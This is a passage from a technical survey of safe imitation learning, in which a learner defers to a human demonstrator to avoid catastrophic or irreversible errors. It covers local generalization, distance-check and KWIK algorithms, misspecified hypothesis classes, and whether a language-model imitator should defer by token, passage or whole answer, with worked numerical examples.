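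The learner never observes the payoffs. When a car gets safely through a junction, nobody can tell whether the chance of a crash was one in a million or one in ten. The learner therefore has to rely on what the demonstrator does.

### Local generalization

Situations rarely repeat exactly, so the learner has to apply an answer from one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that this is nearly safe when the situations are similar. Their condition, local generalization, requires a constant L such that for all situations x and x′ and every round t,

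|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. The left side compares two actions in situation x: the one the demonstrator would take there, and the one they would take in x′. In the paper's example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot is probably safe too. If L is 0.01 per millimeter, copying the decision lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

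This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries a learner makes grows more slowly than T, its worst-case regret is unbounded, even when inputs are random and the demonstrator is certain to avoid catastrophe.

The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections and tosses a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle, where its payoff falls as far as L allows. An answer in one section gives no information about the others, so the learner has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked for help.

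Suppose L is 1 and there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections never get an answer. The learner takes the wrong action in those sections about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of getting through the run is about e^(−11.25), or one in 77,000.

The construction needs far more sections than queries, but far fewer sections than rounds. With a million sections, each wrong action would carry a risk of at most 1 in 2 million, and even a learner that was always wrong would avoid catastrophe with a probability of at least about 61%. If the number of queries grows more slowly than T, some number of sections always meets both conditions. The demonstrator's policy can combine the sections' answers in any way, so the VC dimension of the policy class grows without limit as T increases.

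### Checking the distance before acting

The problem becomes solvable if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class of finite Littlestone dimension. Finite VC dimension is enough if the inputs are "smoothed", meaning the adversary chooses a distribution in each round instead of an exact input. Under that distribution, no set of inputs may be more than 1/σ times as likely as under a fixed baseline distribution, such as the uniform one. The adversary can still favor inputs near a threshold, but it can't keep placing them in an ever-smaller gap around it.

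Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give a more general proof and a concrete algorithm for smoothed inputs and two actions:

1. Choose a finite set of policies that approximates the class, and give them equal weight.
2. When a situation arrives, propose an action at random, with probability equal to the total weight of the policies that favor it.
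3. Find the nearest stored situation in which the demonstrator took the proposed action. If it is farther away than ε, or there is none, defer to the demonstrator and store the new situation with their action.
4. Otherwise take the proposed action.
5. With probability k/T, also use the demonstrator's answer to update the policies, asking for it if necessary. Multiply the weight of every policy that was wrong by 1/e, or about 0.37.

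Suppose that in the stored cases the driver brakes when the car ahead is 20 meters away and doesn't brake at 30 meters, and ε is 1 meter. At 29.5 meters, a proposal not to brake passes the check. At 25 meters, the learner defers whether it has proposed braking or not. It can never take an action on its own that the demonstrator hasn't taken, because no stored case would be close enough.

The random queries limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. Any action that passes the check is one the demonstrator took within a distance of ε, so by local generalization it adds a risk of at most Lε. The expected number of mistakes is of order (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ), where d is the VC dimension. For inputs with n dimensions, the paper sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)) and k to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The risk that the learner adds over the whole run is then of order

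L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of queries is of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d + 1/σ + Dⁿ),

where D is the largest distance between two situations in the run. The bound on the logarithmic regret also divides the first expression by the smallest possible payoff.

With a million rounds, one input dimension and L, d, σ and D all equal to 1, the learner makes about 360 mistakes and 95,000 queries, leaving constants aside. Each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001, so the total is at most 0.36, which is still high, and more input dimensions make it worse. The table shows only the factor T^(−1/(2n+2)), which governs both the added risk and the share of rounds with a query.

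| Input dimensions | ε for a million rounds | Factor for a million rounds | Rounds needed for a factor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |

Although harm only accumulates within a run, the total risk can be lower for longer runs because the learner knows T in advance and is more cautious from the first round if the run will be long. Plaut and colleagues note that a standard trick, restarting with a doubled horizon, removes the need to know T. But if the demonstrator is always safe, the total added risk can't decrease from one round to the next, so a learner that behaves the same way for every horizon can't bring the total to zero unless it never does any harm. It can keep the total small by starting with a long first horizon.

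### Harmless mistakes instead of no mistakes

Thresholds on an interval have an infinite KWIK bound because a KWIK learner must avoid every error, however little harm it would do. Under local generalization, a wrong action very close to the threshold adds almost no risk, so a learner does not have to avoid mistakes there.

Plaut and colleagues have a second algorithm, for one-dimensional inputs, that handles thresholds even when an adversary chooses every input. It divides the line into short intervals, asks for help once in each, and repeats that answer for other inputs in the interval. After an interval has been used for a set number of rounds, the algorithm splits it in half and asks again where needed. With L = 1, intervals of length 0.0001 and a million rounds, it makes at most 50,000 queries and adds a total risk of at most 4%. Unlike the earlier figures, these include all constants.

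For other classes, a KWIK learner asks for help less often than a learner that uses the distance check. One example is a clerk who approves a 20-box form if an odd number of certain boxes are ticked. A KWIK learner abstains at most 20 times. But any two different forms are at least a distance of 1 apart, and ε is below 1, so the distance check makes the learner defer on every form it hasn't stored, out of more than a million possible forms. Changing a single box can reverse the clerk's decision, so similarity between forms is useless here, while the KWIK learner uses the structure of the rule.

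The guarantees also require different assumptions when errors can be fatal. A finite KWIK bound for noise-free labels holds however harmful an error is. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee requires that errors near familiar cases do little harm. They show that finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs would not be enough in general if any departure from the demonstrator's action were fatal. Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian bound on unlikely events doesn't require a measure of distance, but it depends on the true policy's prior weight.

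### Irreversible dynamics

Like regret in selective sampling, the regret defined above covers only the situations the learner reaches. The 2025 follow-up instead compares two separate runs of T steps from the same start, one by the learner and one by the demonstrator. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which the current situation and action determine the probabilities of the next situation. There are no restarts, and some situations may be impossible to leave.

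An example called "Heaven or Hell" shows why the learner needs help. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner without help can only guess, and it can't correct a wrong guess.

The proof converts one kind of guarantee into another in three steps:

1. Start with an algorithm that sees the correct action in every round, and let it see that action only with probability k/T. If its regret over k rounds was R, its regret over T rounds is now at most (T/k)R.
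2. Add the distance check. The bound on the number of mistakes becomes a bound on the total added risk.
3. Leave the algorithm unchanged and apply it to the decision process. If the total added risk is at most r, the loss of reward compared with the demonstrator's run is at most (T + 1)r, when each step is worth up to 1.

The third step works because a "catastrophe" can be any harmful change in where the learner ends up. Local generalization now requires that copying the demonstrator's action from a nearby situation only slightly changes the probabilities of the next situation. If these changes add up to 1% over the run, then even if the learner lost all its remaining reward whenever it ended up somewhere different as a result, the expected loss would be about 1% of the maximum. The learner never observes rewards, so its behavior can't depend on which harm matters, and one guarantee covers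 every kind of harm that satisfies the assumption.

With one input dimension, the growth factor for the lost reward is T^(3/4). Over a million steps, that is about 32,000 out of a possible million. Plaut and colleagues describe this as the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many situations. Earlier work by Maillard and colleagues (2019) and Kosoy (2019) assumed a finite number. However, Kosoy's learner can outperform its demonstrator if the demonstrator takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

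If the class has only finite VC dimension, every next situation must be random enough to count as smoothed. This condition applies to the world as well as the learner, and a car that closes in steadily on the vehicle ahead may not meet it.

### Who supplies the distance?

The learner only has to find the distance to the nearest relevant stored case, without knowing L or how to represent situations as points in space. But the proof assumes that it finds this distance perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. They call building such a detector a major open problem.

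Two camera images of the same junction may be almost identical except for a green light in one and a red light in the other. If the distance between them is 0.01 and driving through the red light lowers the chance of avoiding a crash by 0.5, L must be at least 50, which makes the bound on added risk 50 times larger. A better representation would place the two images far apart. Plaut and colleagues give a similar answer for X-rays, where the risk might jump at exactly 3 mm. But whoever designs or trains that representation must already know which small differences matter, and the dangerous cases are those where they miss one.

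CRSAIL, the robot method that asks about situations far from labeled ones, has the same difficulty. Its check is also less specific, because it ignores which action the imitator is about to take. For example, a nearby case in which the driver braked is no evidence that accelerating is safe.

### When the demonstrator is wrong, slow or absent

Low regret means only that the learner is nearly as safe as the demonstrator. A demonstrator with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe each round has a 63% chance of causing at least one over a million rounds, and so does a learner with zero regret. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a demonstrator who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid applications for which no such person exists.

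The theory assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same situation, so it allows a flawed policy but not an inconsistent one. Suppose a tired driver once accelerates by mistake when the learner defers to them. The algorithm stores that action and never removes it, so accelerating will pass the distance check in every similar situation. The weighted vote may still prevent the learner from accelerating, but the limit of Lε on the harm from a mistake no longer holds.

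The model also assumes that help arrives within the round. A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 60 meters while it waits two seconds for an answer, so it needs a safe way to wait, which the model doesn't provide. Requests are most frequent early, because the learner starts with no stored cases. Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of demonstrations could greatly reduce the number of requests.

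In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) consider a learner that cannot ask for help. It either abstains, for a reward of zero, or follows an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well for one familiar input, and its reward changes at a limited rate with distance from that input. The learner sees a noisy reward when it follows the policy and gets no feedback when it abstains.

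They prove that acting in the first round regardless of the input can give infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. Their algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar input, and stops acting in parts of that region where the rewards show the policy does harm. When inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, its average regret goes to zero.

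This learner has to experience some harm to find out where the policy fails, whereas a learner with a demonstrator can learn from the demonstrator's example. It also works only if abstaining is safe. A loan-screening system can set a doubtful application aside, but a car in the fast lane can't safely do nothing.

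## What happens when no hypothesis matches the human?

The guarantees for KWIK learners, SAGE, and Plaut and colleagues' learner all require the demonstrator's policy to be in the class of policies the learner searches. A human's policy probably isn't, because people act on things the imitator can't observe, and no setting of a neural network's weights is likely to reproduce one person exactly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) adds that the demonstrator and the imitator may not have the same actions available. Even when a person demonstrates by remotely controlling a robot of the same make and model as the imitator, their policy can fall outside the class.

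### Unanimous and wrong

Suppose an imitator has two hypotheses about a driver. In one, the driver brakes when the car ahead is closer than 20 meters, and in the other, the cutoff is 30 meters. The real driver also brakes for pedestrians, which neither rule covers. A pedestrian steps into the road while the car ahead is 50 meters away. Both rules predict that the driver won't brake, so an imitator that uses enumeration drives on without asking. It gets no label, so it keeps both rules and makes the same error at the next pedestrian.

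If the imitator saw every label, the driver's braking would contradict both rules and empty the version space, which would signal that something was wrong. With yes-or-no labels, an enumerating KWIK learner never gets this signal, because it sees a label only when the surviving rules predict different labels, so at least one of them fits whichever label it sees. With numerical labels or more than two actions, a label can contradict every surviving rule.

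An empty version space may mean that no hypothesis matches the human, but one careless label from the demonstrator can also cause it. The learner can't tell from it what to do next, except perhaps to defer on everything.

Random spot checks can supply the missing labels, but checking 1% of the imitator's actions catches only one error in 100 on average. Plaut and colleagues' distance check would also help if local generalization holds. It makes the imitator defer when no similar stored case supports its action, even if every hypothesis supports that action.

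### A rule with a few exceptions

Zhang and Chaudhuri assume the true rule differs from some hypothesis on at most l inputs. The learner knows l but not which inputs are the exceptions. A clerk who follows a standard rule for everyone except three long-standing clients fits this assumption with l = 3.

Even if the class contains only one hypothesis, a learner that may make fewer than l mistakes can't guarantee any finite number of abstentions. Each time it follows the hypothesis on a new input, an adversary can make that input an exception. Once the learner has used up its allowed mistakes, at least one exception may remain, so it has to abstain on every new input. A KWIK learner is in this position from the start, so a single possible exception among infinitely many inputs makes its bound infinite.

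For some infinite classes of Littlestone dimension d, the learner must accept l + d mistakes. For example, if each rule in the class labels at most d inputs "yes", the correct label may be "yes" for as many as l + d inputs, and the learner can't rule out another "yes" until it has found all l + d. Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that randomizing the predictions doesn't remove either limit.

If the learner may make k mistakes and k is at least l, running SOA.DK on the class with all possible exceptions added keeps mistakes and abstentions together to at most

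e(k + 1)|H|^(1/(k + 1 − l)).

The table compares this with the general bound for a class of 1,000 hypotheses that contains the truth.

| Mistakes allowed | Bound with no exceptions | Bound with up to three exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | none |
| 3 | 22 | 10,900 |
| 4 | 20 | 430 |
| 6 | 19 | 107 |

For infinite classes, the bound is (k + 1)e^((2k + 2)/(k + 1 − l − d)) when k is at least l + d. Allowing a few more mistakes than the minimum greatly reduces the bound. With l = 3 and d = 5, it falls from about 590 million for eight mistakes to about 659 for 17.

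However, l limits the total number of exceptions over the whole run. If a driver departs from the best available rule in one of every 1,000 new situations, the fourth exception arrives after about 4,000. The assumption suits a few isolated oddities better than a factor, such as pedestrians, that every hypothesis in the class leaves out.

### Agnostic KWIK learning

A class can also lack the true function but contain one that is always within a small distance D of it, called the approximation error. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) relaxes the KWIK definition to allow for this. The learner must still abstain or predict within a permitted error, but that error has to depend on D as well as ε, because even the best function may be off by D in an unknown direction.

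The learner can still handle a finite class H if labels are exact and it knows D. It keeps every function that has come within D of all the labels so far. If the remaining functions' predictions span at most 2D, it predicts the midpoint, which is within D of the best function's prediction and therefore within 2D of the truth. If they span more than 2D, it abstains. No label can be within D of both the highest and lowest predictions, so each abstention removes at least one function. The learner therefore abstains at most |H| − 1 times, as with enumeration, but its predictions may now be wrong by up to 2D.

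Infinite classes can be much harder. For the functions θx from earlier, with θ between −1 and 1 and inputs between 0 and 1, one exact label at a nonzero input determines θ if the class contains the truth. Now suppose D is 0.01 and the learner must stay within 0.021 of the truth. If every label so far is zero and the largest labeled input is x, then θ could be anywhere from −0.01/x to 0.01/x. The learner has to abstain on any input more than 10% larger than x, so an adversary that raises the input by just over 10% each time can force 48 abstentions. With a permitted error of 0.03, the adversary can force only six.

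Szita and Szepesvári found that learning in their agnostic KWIK framework can be substantially slower than standard KWIK learning, even on simple problems. They also showed that an efficient agnostic KWIK learner for a model of the environment still gives an efficient reinforcement learning algorithm. This result is more useful for an agent that plans for reward than for an imitator, because an imitator whose action probabilities may be off by 2D could still take actions that the demonstrator never takes.

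*The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests the stronger condition that one candidate is closer to the truth than all the others by a fixed factor on every input. Suppose the true probability of braking is 0.7 and two models give 0.65 and 0.8. Comparing squared errors, as Diuk and colleagues' algorithm does, still favors the better model, though both are wrong. But the condition fails if one model is better on highways and the other in towns.

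### Competing with the best expert

Label-efficient prediction doesn't need realizability because it compares the learner only with the best expert in hindsight, and there is always a best expert, however the labels are produced. With 16 experts, 1,000 labels and 10,000 rounds, expected regret is at most 745. If the best expert matches the demonstrator on 90% of rounds, the learner makes at most 1,745 errors in expectation. If the best expert matches on only 60%, that limit rises to 4,745, even though the regret bound is still 745.

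The learner therefore gives up any assurance about individual predictions. In *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017), Cortes and colleagues observe that KWIK learning is a special case of their regret framework, in which the learner sees every label, a wrong answer has infinite loss and an abstention has finite loss. If every expert makes even one mistake, the best expert's loss is infinite, so a regret bound is useless.

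Unlike KWIK feedback, random queries can usefully fall on cases where all the experts agree. From 1,000 randomly sampled labels, the designer can estimate the learner's overall error rate to within about three percentage points, and so discover that the class is poor. The sample may still miss a rare error, such as driving on when a pedestrian steps out.

*Practical, Provably-Correct Interactive Learning in the Realizable Setting* (2021) proves that any active classifier designed to work even when no hypothesis matches the human is suboptimal, in the worst case, on some problems where a hypothesis does match.

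### When better answers don't help

Li's thesis on agnostic reinforcement learning bears on whether richer feedback can make up for a poor hypothesis class. In its setting, an imitator tries to earn as much reward as a demonstrator. For any situation and action, the demonstrator can say how much total reward to expect if they took over after that action.

If the demonstrator's policy is in the class, the AggreVaTe algorithm needs on the order of H²A log|Π|/ε² answers from the demonstrator, where H is the number of steps, A the number of actions, |Π| the number of policies in the class and ε the permitted loss of reward. If the policy is outside the class, the imitator may need a number of answers proportional to the class's "spanning capacity", which is roughly how many combinations of situation and action its policies can reach at a single step in the worst deterministic environment. The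 spanning capacity can be as large as the number of policies in the class. A learner without a demonstrator has the same dependence on it, so the answers bring no statistical gain.

Li's proof uses a series of left-or-right choices. Each policy in the class is a fixed sequence of turns, and one of these sequences earns the full reward. The others lead at random to one of about 2^H final situations, each with its own correct action. The demonstrator knows all of those actions, so they expect the full reward after either turn at almost every earlier point. Their answers at those points therefore don't reveal which sequence is correct. The imitator has to search through the sequences or learn a huge table of final actions.

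With 40 steps, the class can contain about 550 billion sequences. Ignoring constants, AggreVaTe's bound for a class of that size and a permitted loss of 1/4 is about 1.4 million answers if the class contains the demonstrator's policy.

The class in this example contains a policy that earns as much as the demonstrator, but that policy behaves differently from the demonstrator, so the demonstrator's knowledge doesn't help the imitator find it. The result also applies if the demonstrator only shows the right action, which is less informative. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) first presented the result and leaves open which further assumptions would make the demonstrator's answers useful.

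### A policy that is nearly right

Cohen and colleagues call the realizability assumption one of the main weaknesses of their results, since a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real one exactly. They don't analyze approximate realizability, but they consider it plausible that if the best approximation in the class makes a bad event unlikely, the imitator will too.

The policy that best predicts the human overall may not be the safest one. Suppose a driver turns left at a junction 70% of the time and never crosses a railroad while the warning lights are flashing. Policy A gives a left turn a 65% chance and also never crosses on flashing lights. Policy B gives a left turn a 71% chance but has a 2% chance of crossing on flashing lights. They start with equal weight, α is 0.01, and the car hasn't yet come to a railroad. B predicts the turns slightly better, so after about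 850 queries A's share of the weight typically falls below 1% and A leaves the top set. The imitator then follows B alone, including at the railroad. If A were exactly right, its chance of ever leaving the top set would be at most 2%.

This example doesn't contradict the conjecture, because B is the better predictor of the data so far. But it shows that having a safe and fairly accurate policy in the class isn't enough.

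Later work has made progress on approximate realizability for imitators that learn from recorded runs. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares two policies' distributions over whole runs, p and q, using the squared Hellinger distance ∫(√p − √q)². If a run's reward lies between 0 and 1, the imitator's expected loss is at most the square root of this number.

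Suppose a policy is trained by choosing the one in the class that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the class contains the demonstrator's policy, the squared distance between the trained policy and the demonstrator's shrinks to zero at a rate that doesn't depend on H, the number of steps in a run. If the class doesn't contain it, the trained policy's squared distance may be larger than that of the best policy in the class by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H. For example, if the best policy has a squared distance of 0.0001 and a run has 1,000 steps, the limit on the loss is 0.01 for the best policy but about 0.3 for the trained one, ignoring constants.

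Rohatgi and colleagues show that an estimator based on whole runs can keep this factor constant but is impractical to compute. For any method that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the online imitation methods, the factor is at least proportional to H in the worst case. None of these results bounds how often an imitator would have to defer.

Asking the demonstrator about the imitator's own actions can help even in a single-step task, according to *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (2026). Suppose an imitator can give only two answers, and the demonstrator gives both so rarely that neither appears in the recorded data. The data can't show which answer is better, but the demonstrator's probabilities for them might. This works only if answers the demonstrator is more likely to give also tend to earn more reward. A language model can report these probabilities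 when it is the demonstrator, but a person usually can't.

### How large is a class that contains a person?

One remedy is to use a larger hypothesis class. If a clerk makes decisions from a form with 20 checkboxes, only the class of all possible rules is sure to contain the clerk's rule. Its KWIK bound is 1,048,576, the number of possible forms, so the learner can do no better than memorize the decision for each form. If the decision can also depend on the previous form, the bound is about 1.1 trillion. Even this class leaves out the effects of moods and conversations, and any randomness in the clerk's choices.

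Cohen and colleagues' class of all linear-time programs is much broader, but it may still not contain a person's policy. If it does, but the policy's program is ten bits longer than the designer expected, the query limit for a fixed chance of failure rises by a factor of about a trillion.

The table shows how the guarantees change when a class grows from 1,000 to a million equally likely rules. The first two rows give the worst case for classes of each size.

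| Guarantee | 1,000 rules | A million rules |
|---|---|---|
| KWIK bound | 999 | 999,999 |
| Mistakes and abstentions together, with one mistake allowed | 44 | 1,413 |
| Top-set imitator's limit on the sum of cubes, with two actions and a 5% chance of failure | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| Label-efficient regret with 1,000 labels in 10,000 rounds | 1,175 | 1,662 |

Regret grows so slowly with the number of rules that a designer can include many more of them. The KWIK and top-set learners need realizability, meaning that some rule in the set matches the human. Adding rules makes this more plausible, but it can weaken these learners' guarantees far more.

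The structure of the added rules matters as well as their number. Suppose a designer starts with a linear function of ten variables and adds a term for the product of every pair. The new class is far richer, but its KWIK bound for noise-free labels rises only from 10 to 55. The added terms help if the demonstrator weighs pairs of considerations together. To find out, the designer needs labels from cases where the linear functions consistent with earlier labels all agree.

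## Should an imitator that writes long sequences defer by token, by passage or by whole answer?

The guarantees so far are stated in rounds, so the designer of an imitator that writes reports or letters has to decide what counts as a round. It could be one token (a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models write), one passage or one whole answer. An imitator that defers on only 0.1% of tokens still has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of interrupting the demonstrator at least once in a 1,000-token answer.

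Failure probabilities add up in a similar way. If the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure per answer and divides it equally among 1,000 tokens, each token can have at most a 0.005% chance of failure. If the imitator defers by whole answer, the designer can use the 5% directly.

The unit also determines how much the demonstrator may have to write under a KWIK bound. With 1,000 candidate rules and noise-free labels, an enumerating learner defers at most 999 times, whether it defers by token or by answer. But if answers are 1,000 tokens long, the demonstrator writes at most 999 tokens when the learner defers by token, and up to 999,000 when it defers by answer.

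### Two models and ten symbols

Cohen and colleagues' Bayesian imitator takes each action with the lowest probability assigned to it by any model in its top set, and defers with the remaining probability. An action can be any size. Their simulated travel agent makes four yes-or-no choices per recommendation, which they treat as a single action.

Suppose the top set contains two models of how the demonstrator writes a text of ten symbols, each A or B. Model 1 gives A a probability of 0.5 at every position, and model 2 gives it 0.6. The imitator learns nothing until the text is finished.

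If the imitator decides symbol by symbol, it writes A with probability 0.5, writes B with probability 0.4, and defers with probability 0.1. It finishes the ten-symbol text alone with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the demonstrator writes one symbol on average.

If the imitator decides by whole sequence, it uses the lower of the two models' probabilities for each of the 1,024 possible texts. Model 1 gives every text a probability of 1/1,024. Model 2 gives a text with k As a probability of 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰⁻ᵏ, which is lower than 1/1,024 when k is 5 or less. The lower values add up to 0.367 for those texts and 0.377 for the rest, so the imitator acts alone 74% of the time. Otherwise the demonstrator writes all ten symbols, so it writes an average of about 2.6 symbols per text.

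The difference grows with length.

| Symbols in the text | By symbol: finishes alone | By symbol: demonstrator writes | By whole text: acts alone | By whole text: demonstrator writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 1 | 74% | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 10 | 31% | 69 |
| 1,000 | almost never | 100 | 0.1% | 999 |

The choice also affects safety. Suppose model 1 is correct. If the imitator decides by symbol, the probability that either it or the demonstrator writes A is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55, which is 1.1 times the demonstrator's rate. Ten As in a row are therefore 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as likely as if the demonstrator wrote everything. If the imitator decides by whole text, they are only 1.26 times as likely.

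### The general inequality

Deciding by whole text never lowers the chance of finishing alone. Let pᵢ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) be the probability that model i gives to symbol yₜ after the earlier symbols. For any text y of n symbols,

minᵢ Πₜ pᵢ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) ≥ Πₜ minᵢ pᵢ(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁).

This holds because each factor in a model's product is at least as large as the lowest value at that position, so every model's product, including the smallest, is at least as large as the right-hand side. Summed over all texts, the left side is the chance that a whole-text imitator acts alone, and the right side is the chance that a symbol-by-symbol imitator finishes alone.

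The text AB shows where the difference comes from. The models give it probabilities of 0.25 and 0.24, so the whole-text imitator uses the lower one, 0.24. The symbol-by-symbol imitator multiplies model 1's lower probability for A by model 2's lower probability for B, which gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, less than either model assigns to AB.

The proof assumes that the top set doesn't change partway through a text. Cohen and colleagues' imitator meets this condition whenever it finishes a text without deferring, because it updates its weights only after it defers.

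If each symbol's probabilities don't depend on earlier symbols, the demonstrator writes no more symbols on average when the imitator defers by symbol than when it defers by whole text. Two models agree at least as much about one symbol as about a whole text containing it, because ignoring the other symbols can't increase their disagreement. The imitator is therefore no more likely to defer on any one symbol than on the whole text.

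The same arithmetic appears in speculative decoding, where a small language model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. The random rule for accepting and correcting tokens keeps the output's distribution identical to the large model's. In *Block Verification Accelerates Speculative Decoding*, Sun, Mendlovic and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the large model writes A a third of the time and the small one writes it two thirds of the time. Checking each token separately accepts an average of 10/9 tokens out of every two drafted, while an ideal joint check accepts 12/9. Their practical method accepts 11/9, and they prove that no other method that preserves the large model's distribution produces more tokens on average. It made decoding 5% to 8% faster in their tests.

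### Whole texts rarely overlap

An imitator can apply the minimum rule to whole texts without listing every possible text. It draws a text from one model, then divides the lowest probability that any model assigns to that text by the probability that the model it drew from assigns to it. It keeps the text with probability equal to this ratio and otherwise defers.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a similar method to combine several models when some may be unsafe. The system makes up to R attempts before it abstains. In its most cautious setting, a single attempt with the two models above succeeds 74% of the time. With four attempts, the system abstains 0.4% of the time, but the guarantee is weaker because a harmful output may be up to four times as likely as under the safest model.

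More attempts don't help much if the models almost never agree. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between even safe language models may shrink exponentially with output length. A related rule for copyright protection involves a similar choice of unit. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) applied it to language models token by token, and *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes that the exact rule may be hard to compute for models that write text in sequence.

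Long actions also weaken Cohen and colleagues' query bound, which is proportional to the number of possible actions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible 1,000-token answers has about 4,700 digits. The bound was already far too loose for the travel agent, so this doesn't show how often a whole-answer imitator would defer in practice. But it does mean that the theorem gives no useful limit on deferrals when the unit is a whole answer.

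### Can a person supply one token?

Deciding by token minimizes the demonstrator's writing in the example, but it requires the demonstrator to supply one word and let the imitator continue the sentence, which people don't normally do. Suppose the imitator has written "You are" and defers. The demonstrator plans to write "not only eligible but also entitled to back pay" and supplies the first word, "not". The imitator then resumes with "eligible". Its probabilities may be right on average, but "You are not eligible" is the opposite of what the demonstrator meant.

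The theory also assumes that the demonstrator has a probability for every next token after any text, including text they would never have written. A person who dislikes the first half of a sentence may want to delete it, but the imitator can learn from that only if deletion is an available action.

A natural solution is to let the demonstrator keep writing for a while. This doesn't undermine Cohen and colleagues' safety argument if the rule for returning control depends only on the text already written, since every extra token comes from the demonstrator and is a valid label. But if the demonstrator returns control whenever they are about to write something routine, the labels over-represent unusual choices, and the imitator may learn the wrong probabilities.

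### Handing over for a stretch

Robotics researchers dealt with a similar problem before language models became common. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on a demonstrator as

B = L·C + D,

where C is the number of switches of control in either direction, D is the number of actions the demonstrator takes, and L is the time per switch, measured in actions. Ten interventions of two actions each have a burden of 20L + 20. Two interventions of ten actions each have a burden of only 4L + 20.

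An earlier method, SafeDAgger, hands control to the demonstrator when a classifier predicts that the robot's action would differ too much from the demonstrator's, and returns control to the robot as soon as the predicted difference is small enough. LazyDAgger starts an intervention in the same way but uses a stricter test to end it. While the demonstrator is in control, the robot can compare its proposed action with the demonstrator's actual one, and it resumes control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold.

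Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric with a person's help. In ten trials each, LazyDAgger succeeded eight times and SafeDAgger twice. LazyDAgger needed fewer switches (21 instead of 53) but more human actions (43 instead of 34). Its burden on the person was therefore lower if a switch took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot didn't ask for help even though its action differed greatly from the person's, and the method has no guarantee against this.

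We can also use the burden formula to choose the unit of deferral for text. As an example, we use the same two models with 1,000 symbols and assume that every deferral requires two switches.

| Unit | Deferrals | Symbols the demonstrator writes | Burden if L = 0 | Burden if L = 5 | Burden if L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 | 10,100 |
| Ten symbols | 26 | 256 | 256 | 510 | 2,800 |
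| Whole text | 1 | 999 | 999 | 1,010 | 1,100 |

Of these three units, single symbols are best only if a switch takes no longer than writing about one symbol, which may be realistic when a larger model supplies the missing tokens. Ten-symbol passages are best for slower switches, until a switch takes about 15 times as long as writing a symbol. Beyond that, the demonstrator should write the whole text. A switch could easily take that long for a person who has to stop other work and read a draft before continuing it.

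LazyDAgger's test for returning control is harder to apply to text. The robot could measure the distance between two movements, but a person's sentence and an imitator's may start with different words even when they have the same meaning.

### Decision points and meanings

Most tokens in a letter about a benefits claim matter little. The letter's effect may depend on three choices: whether to approve the claim, how much to pay and when. If the imitator defers only on these, a 5% failure probability per letter allows about 1.7% per choice instead of 0.005% per token. The demonstrator can also make these choices without having to continue the imitator's sentence. Kalai and colleagues note that models overlap more on constrained answers like these than on free text.

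However, someone has to identify the decision points in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover the rest of the letter. An imitator could get all three choices right and still add a promise the clerk would never make.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compares whether ten language models favored answering or abstaining at the first token with what they did in the full answer. The two disagreed in only 2.4% of cases, mostly because the model began to answer and then abstained. For short factual questions, checking the first token may be enough to predict whether a model will abstain, but it doesn't show whether abstaining is the right choice.

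Comparing texts by meaning instead of wording can prevent many needless deferrals. Suppose one model writes "Your claim is approved" 90% of the time and "We have approved your claim" 10% of the time, while another model does the reverse. Their overlap is 20% by wording and 100% by meaning. Grouping texts by meaning can never reduce the overlap, for the same reason that ignoring some of the symbols can't.

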